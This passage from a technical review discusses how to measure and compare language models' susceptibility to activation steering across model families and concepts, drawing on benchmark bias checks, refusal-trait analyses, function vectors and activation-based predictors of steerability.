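The researchers split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using one half's models, they selected the 50% of items with the smallest family gaps, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulties. They then ranked the other half's models on these items and compared this ranking with their ranking on the full benchmark. Dropping half the items always reverses the order of some closely ranked models, so they repeated the comparison with 1,000 random selections of the same size and mix.

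The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. Pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed with low-gap items | Reversed with random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
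| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Some of this instability was unrelated to family, since close pairs from the *same* family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than with random items in the first four benchmarks. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. This larger excess also depended on how the researchers adjusted for ability. It was originally 16.9 to 28.6 points across the four benchmarks, but 7.5 to 23.1 points with a different estimation method.

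No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't justify a fixed correction for, say, Qwen models. Zheng and Yang point out that the selected items aren't a better test, because a family gap may reflect a real difference in a skill the benchmark is supposed to cover. A steering study can use the same check without deciding which inputs are right. If two models swap ranks in susceptibility when the study leaves out the inputs with large family gaps, it should report them as tied.

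### When the bias comes from mixing several traits

Model families can also appear to differ because a benchmark measures several traits at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to see whether one tendency to refuse could explain all the answers.

A single trait predicted held-out answers less well than separate traits for different kinds of request. The best item response model with a single trait had a log loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with one trait each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The traits for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, but the copyright trait had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with these two. Reproducing a protected text depends largely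 on whether the model has memorised it, which has little to do with a willingness to refuse. Without the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, but the gain was small (0.278 compared with 0.293).

They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal and tested whether answers to each prompt still differed by developer within each band. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer differences. Thirteen prompts exceeded the threshold when they matched models on the single overall trait, but only one did when they matched models separately on each of the three traits.

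This fits the idea that most of the apparent bias came from mixing traits. If one developer's models are stricter about copyright and another's about direct requests, models with equal totals will differ on both kinds of prompt. The evidence is not conclusive, because a separate copyright score also absorbs any real difference between the developers on copyright. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and note that models from one developer are not independent.

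The same study shows that a gap in average scores can occur without differential functioning. Closed models passed far more prompts than open ones (mean scores of 0.78 and 0.51), but no prompt exceeded the threshold for differential functioning after matching.

A concept such as sycophancy may combine flattery with giving in to objections. If a prompt moves one model family mainly on flattery and another mainly on giving in, many inputs will seem biased. The evaluator should try splitting the concept before discarding any inputs.

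### Three steering methods in many families

Even with good anchors, we would not know whether a family's susceptibility carries over from one steering method to another. The results of Da Silva and colleagues suggest that it may not, though their three methods differ from adding an ordinary steering vector.

DoLa compares the model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two. Its inventors hoped this would bring out factual knowledge stored in the later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On one accuracy measure of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it raised Llama 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32 and Pythia 6.9B's from 0.23 to 0.26. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B's score fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

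Function vectors and task vectors replace worked examples in the prompt. The experimenter shows a model several examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and records activations that are supposed to represent the task. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, which the experimenter uses to overwrite the activation at that layer when the model processes a new word without examples.

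The researchers used 11 tasks and measured how often the vector recovered a given fraction of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples:

| Share of model–task combinations | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the share of combinations in which function vectors recovered 90%. An evaluator who used the defaults would have mistaken unsuitable settings for low susceptibility in many models. The remaining variation followed no clear pattern. Architectural features such as the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size did not explain it, and the researchers could not run controlled experiments on training data or methods.

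Models that were trained further after pretraining, for example by instruction tuning, did better on average with function vectors and worse with task vectors. If one susceptibility governed both methods, the further training should have changed both results in the same direction. However, these tests measure ability rather than dispositions, and they use recovered accuracy, not a shift in log-odds.

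### Why log-odds are not a common unit for concepts

Log-odds are calculated the same way for every concept, but their meaning depends on the inputs and the scoring. A less consistent judge can record half the gain for the same texts, so a gain of 4 on formality and 2 on honesty doesn't show that steering changed formality more.

The steering equation doesn't supply a common unit either, because the analyst sets s = 1 for the reference model separately within each concept. The s values can show that model B responds more than the reference on formality and less on honesty, but not whether formality is easier to steer than honesty.

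A company may still need to know which of two concepts is easier to steer. It can compare them using a measure that doesn't depend on either scale, such as how much accuracy a model loses on general benchmarks when steering is strong enough to succeed on 90% of the company's requests. The result applies only to those requests and those definitions of success.

### Three ways to combine concepts

The simplest method is to rank the models within each concept and check whether the rankings agree. Ranks don't depend on units, but they discard the distances between models, so a model that is slightly ahead counts the same as one that is far ahead.

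A hierarchical model keeps the distances. Let G be a model's average gain in log-odds on one concept from a standard set of prompts. Then

ln G = u + g + r,

where u belongs to the concept, g to the model, and r to the combination of the two. The general part of susceptibility is g, and the concept-specific part is r. Changing a concept's unit multiplies every model's gain on it by the same number, which changes only u. The same is true of the prompts' potency for that concept.

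| Gain in log-odds | Formality | Honesty | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Model C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

In this invented example, model B gains twice as much as model A on every concept, so the ratio between them is the same across concepts. Model C gains four times as much as A on formality and sycophancy but only the same amount on honesty. C's geometric mean gain is 2.5 times A's, and its honesty gain is far below what that mean predicts. A scoring method that doubled every honesty gain would leave all these comparisons unchanged.

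If the specific parts are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the models' log gains on any two concepts is var(g)/(var(g) + var(r)). A value near 1 would mean that one number per model is nearly enough, while a value near 0 would mean that susceptibility has to be measured separately for every concept. The logarithm is defined only for positive gains, so a concept on which steering backfires on average needs a version of the statistical model without logarithms.

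A multidimensional model allows some pairs of concepts to be more closely related than others. Susceptibility to formality might correlate with susceptibility to long words, and susceptibility to flattery with susceptibility to false agreement. The model has to estimate a separate correlation for each pair, or 45 for ten concepts. Eight language models are too few for this, because their results vary in at most seven independent directions. Stewart and colleagues could distinguish three traits with 81 models, but those traits were tendencies to refuse, not responses to steering. With fewer than a few dozen models, the hierarchical version is more realistic.

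### What would show a general susceptibility

If susceptibility is a general property of models, the models that are easy to steer toward one concept should also be easy to steer toward others. Tan and colleagues found that the same concepts tended to be steerable in two models. Results like this are sometimes taken as evidence of a general property, but they concern u, the concept term, and two models are too few to show that some models are easier to steer across concepts.

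A suitable dataset would contain many models from many families, at least ten concepts, the same graded prompts for every model, and unsteered runs. The analyst would estimate each model's general susceptibility, g, from half of the concepts and use it to predict the model's gains on the other half. If these predictions were no better than those made by assuming every model is equally susceptible, g would have no practical use.

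The number of models limits what such a study can conclude. If the correlation between two concepts is 0.5 across ten independent models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 40 models it runs from 0.2 to 0.7.

Two faults could produce a false general factor. First, if the unit of dose is too large for one model, that model's gains will be inflated on every concept. This is a serious risk with steering vectors, so the analyst should check whether a model's g from vectors agrees with its g from prompts. Second, if "yes" always expresses the concept, a model that readily shifts towards "yes" will seem easy to steer on every concept, so the answer format has to vary within each concept.

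Da Silva and colleagues released the results of their function-vector experiments, which cover many models and 11 tasks, so someone could fit the hierarchical model to them. The researchers saw almost no pattern in which combinations of model and task worked, except that many models did poorly when translating from English. This lack of pattern suggests that the general part of susceptibility is small. But each task had only 50 test items, and noise in the results also looks like concept-specific variation.

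### Predicting steerability from activations

Measurements of a model's activations may explain part of the concept-specific variation before anyone steers the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested two of them on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine between the steering vector v and the individual differences from which it was built:

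(1/N) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, v).

It is 1 if every pair of examples gives the same direction. *Separability* measures how little the positive and negative examples overlap along the steering direction:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋)),

where m and var are the mean and variance of each group's positions on that line. If the means are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 1 when both are 2. Datasets with higher values of either measure had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering backfired.

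In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Within each model, its correlation with the steerability slope across datasets and layers was between 0.69 and 0.82. Over all models, the correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement predicted the slope nearly as well.

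*Linear accessibility* is how often the correct next token ranks first when the model's final conversion into token scores is applied to activations from an intermediate layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested this measure on 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each. In each of five models, the highest accessibility across all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Accessibility in one model also predicted steering in another, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.88, so researchers could use a small model to screen concepts for a large one.

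These high figures depend on the design. Across sets of prompts that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Including concepts with no accessibility also raises the correlation, because they had almost no steering effect. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though still at least 0.84 in three others. All the answers were single tokens, so it is unclear how useful the measure is for a property of a whole paragraph, such as formality.

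Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models, judging each setting by the free text the model wrote. Directional agreement, measured just before the model began its answer, helped locate good layers. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found, with almost no loss in the final score. The restriction noticeably hurt results in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

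They also measured how much a concept's direction changes from question to question. They built each vector from five pairs of contrasting prompts applied to 100 questions. *Granularity* is the average cosine between prompt-pair differences from the same question, divided by the average cosine over all differences. Averages of 0.6 and 0.5 give a granularity of 1.2, which means one direction fits most questions. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give a granularity of 3, which means the prompt pairs produce similar directions within each question, but those directions vary between questions. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score and at 0.44 with the number of trials needed. In a small analysis of variance, the variation between questions closely tracked granularity, while differences between prompts explained only part of the disagreement.

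High granularity should appear as a wide spread in k in the steering equation, because a single vector points the right way for some inputs and the wrong way for others. Researchers could test this by comparing the vector with each input's own direction.

### Why other studies find no relationship

The study of 50 behaviours, however, found no meaningful link between separation and steering success. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also found none. They gave three models questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and steered the models towards mentioning the hint in their reasoning. They also trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether a model would mention it. In each model, the classifiers' accuracy was unrelated to the steering effect across four kinds of hint.

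A relationship would be hard to see with only four hints and with the classifiers' AUROC on those questions spanning just 0.61 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Differences in method probably explain more of the conflict.

Vector length may partly explain these correlations. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the effect per multiple of the raw vector, so a longer vector gives a steeper slope, and the squared length is also the numerator of their best predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio. Directional agreement is also related to length, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel and leave a shorter average. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to the same length, which removes this source of correlation. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in most models the signal-to-noise ratio predicted steering better than either its numerator or its denominator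 alone. Directional agreement also predicted how often steering backfired, which depends on the vector's direction and not its length if the response is linear.

The studies also define separation differently. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a trained classifier separated the classes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, although steering at the early layers had no effect. A classifier can use any difference in the activations, including differences that later layers do not use. High classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that steering will work. The evidence is stronger when the concept can be read from the activations through the model's own output step, at least for single-token answers.

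Most of the positive results used training examples and test inputs from the same dataset, so separation could reflect either a good vector or easy inputs. Nguyen and colleagues varied the training examples and test inputs independently. In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of their models, a vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on another kind as a vector built for that other kind, and the effect depended mainly on the test questions. If that holds for other concepts, evaluators should predict steerability from the inputs they want to steer, not from the examples used to build the vector.

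An analyst can add any of these measurements to the hierarchical model as a covariate x:

ln G = u + g + β·x + r.

Measuring x is useful if it improves predictions for concepts left out of the fitting. Because x describes a particular vector in a particular model, it helps predict the product of susceptibility and potency but cannot separate them. To settle the conflict, researchers could take several dozen concepts, give all the vectors the same length relative to the activations, and choose the layers by one rule. They would measure x on both the training examples and the test inputs, and score both multiple-choice answers and free text. If β fell to zero once the vectors had equal lengths, the published correlations would mostly reflect the unit of dose. If β stayed positive only for multiple-choice answers, x would do little to predict how a model's ordinary writing responds to steering.
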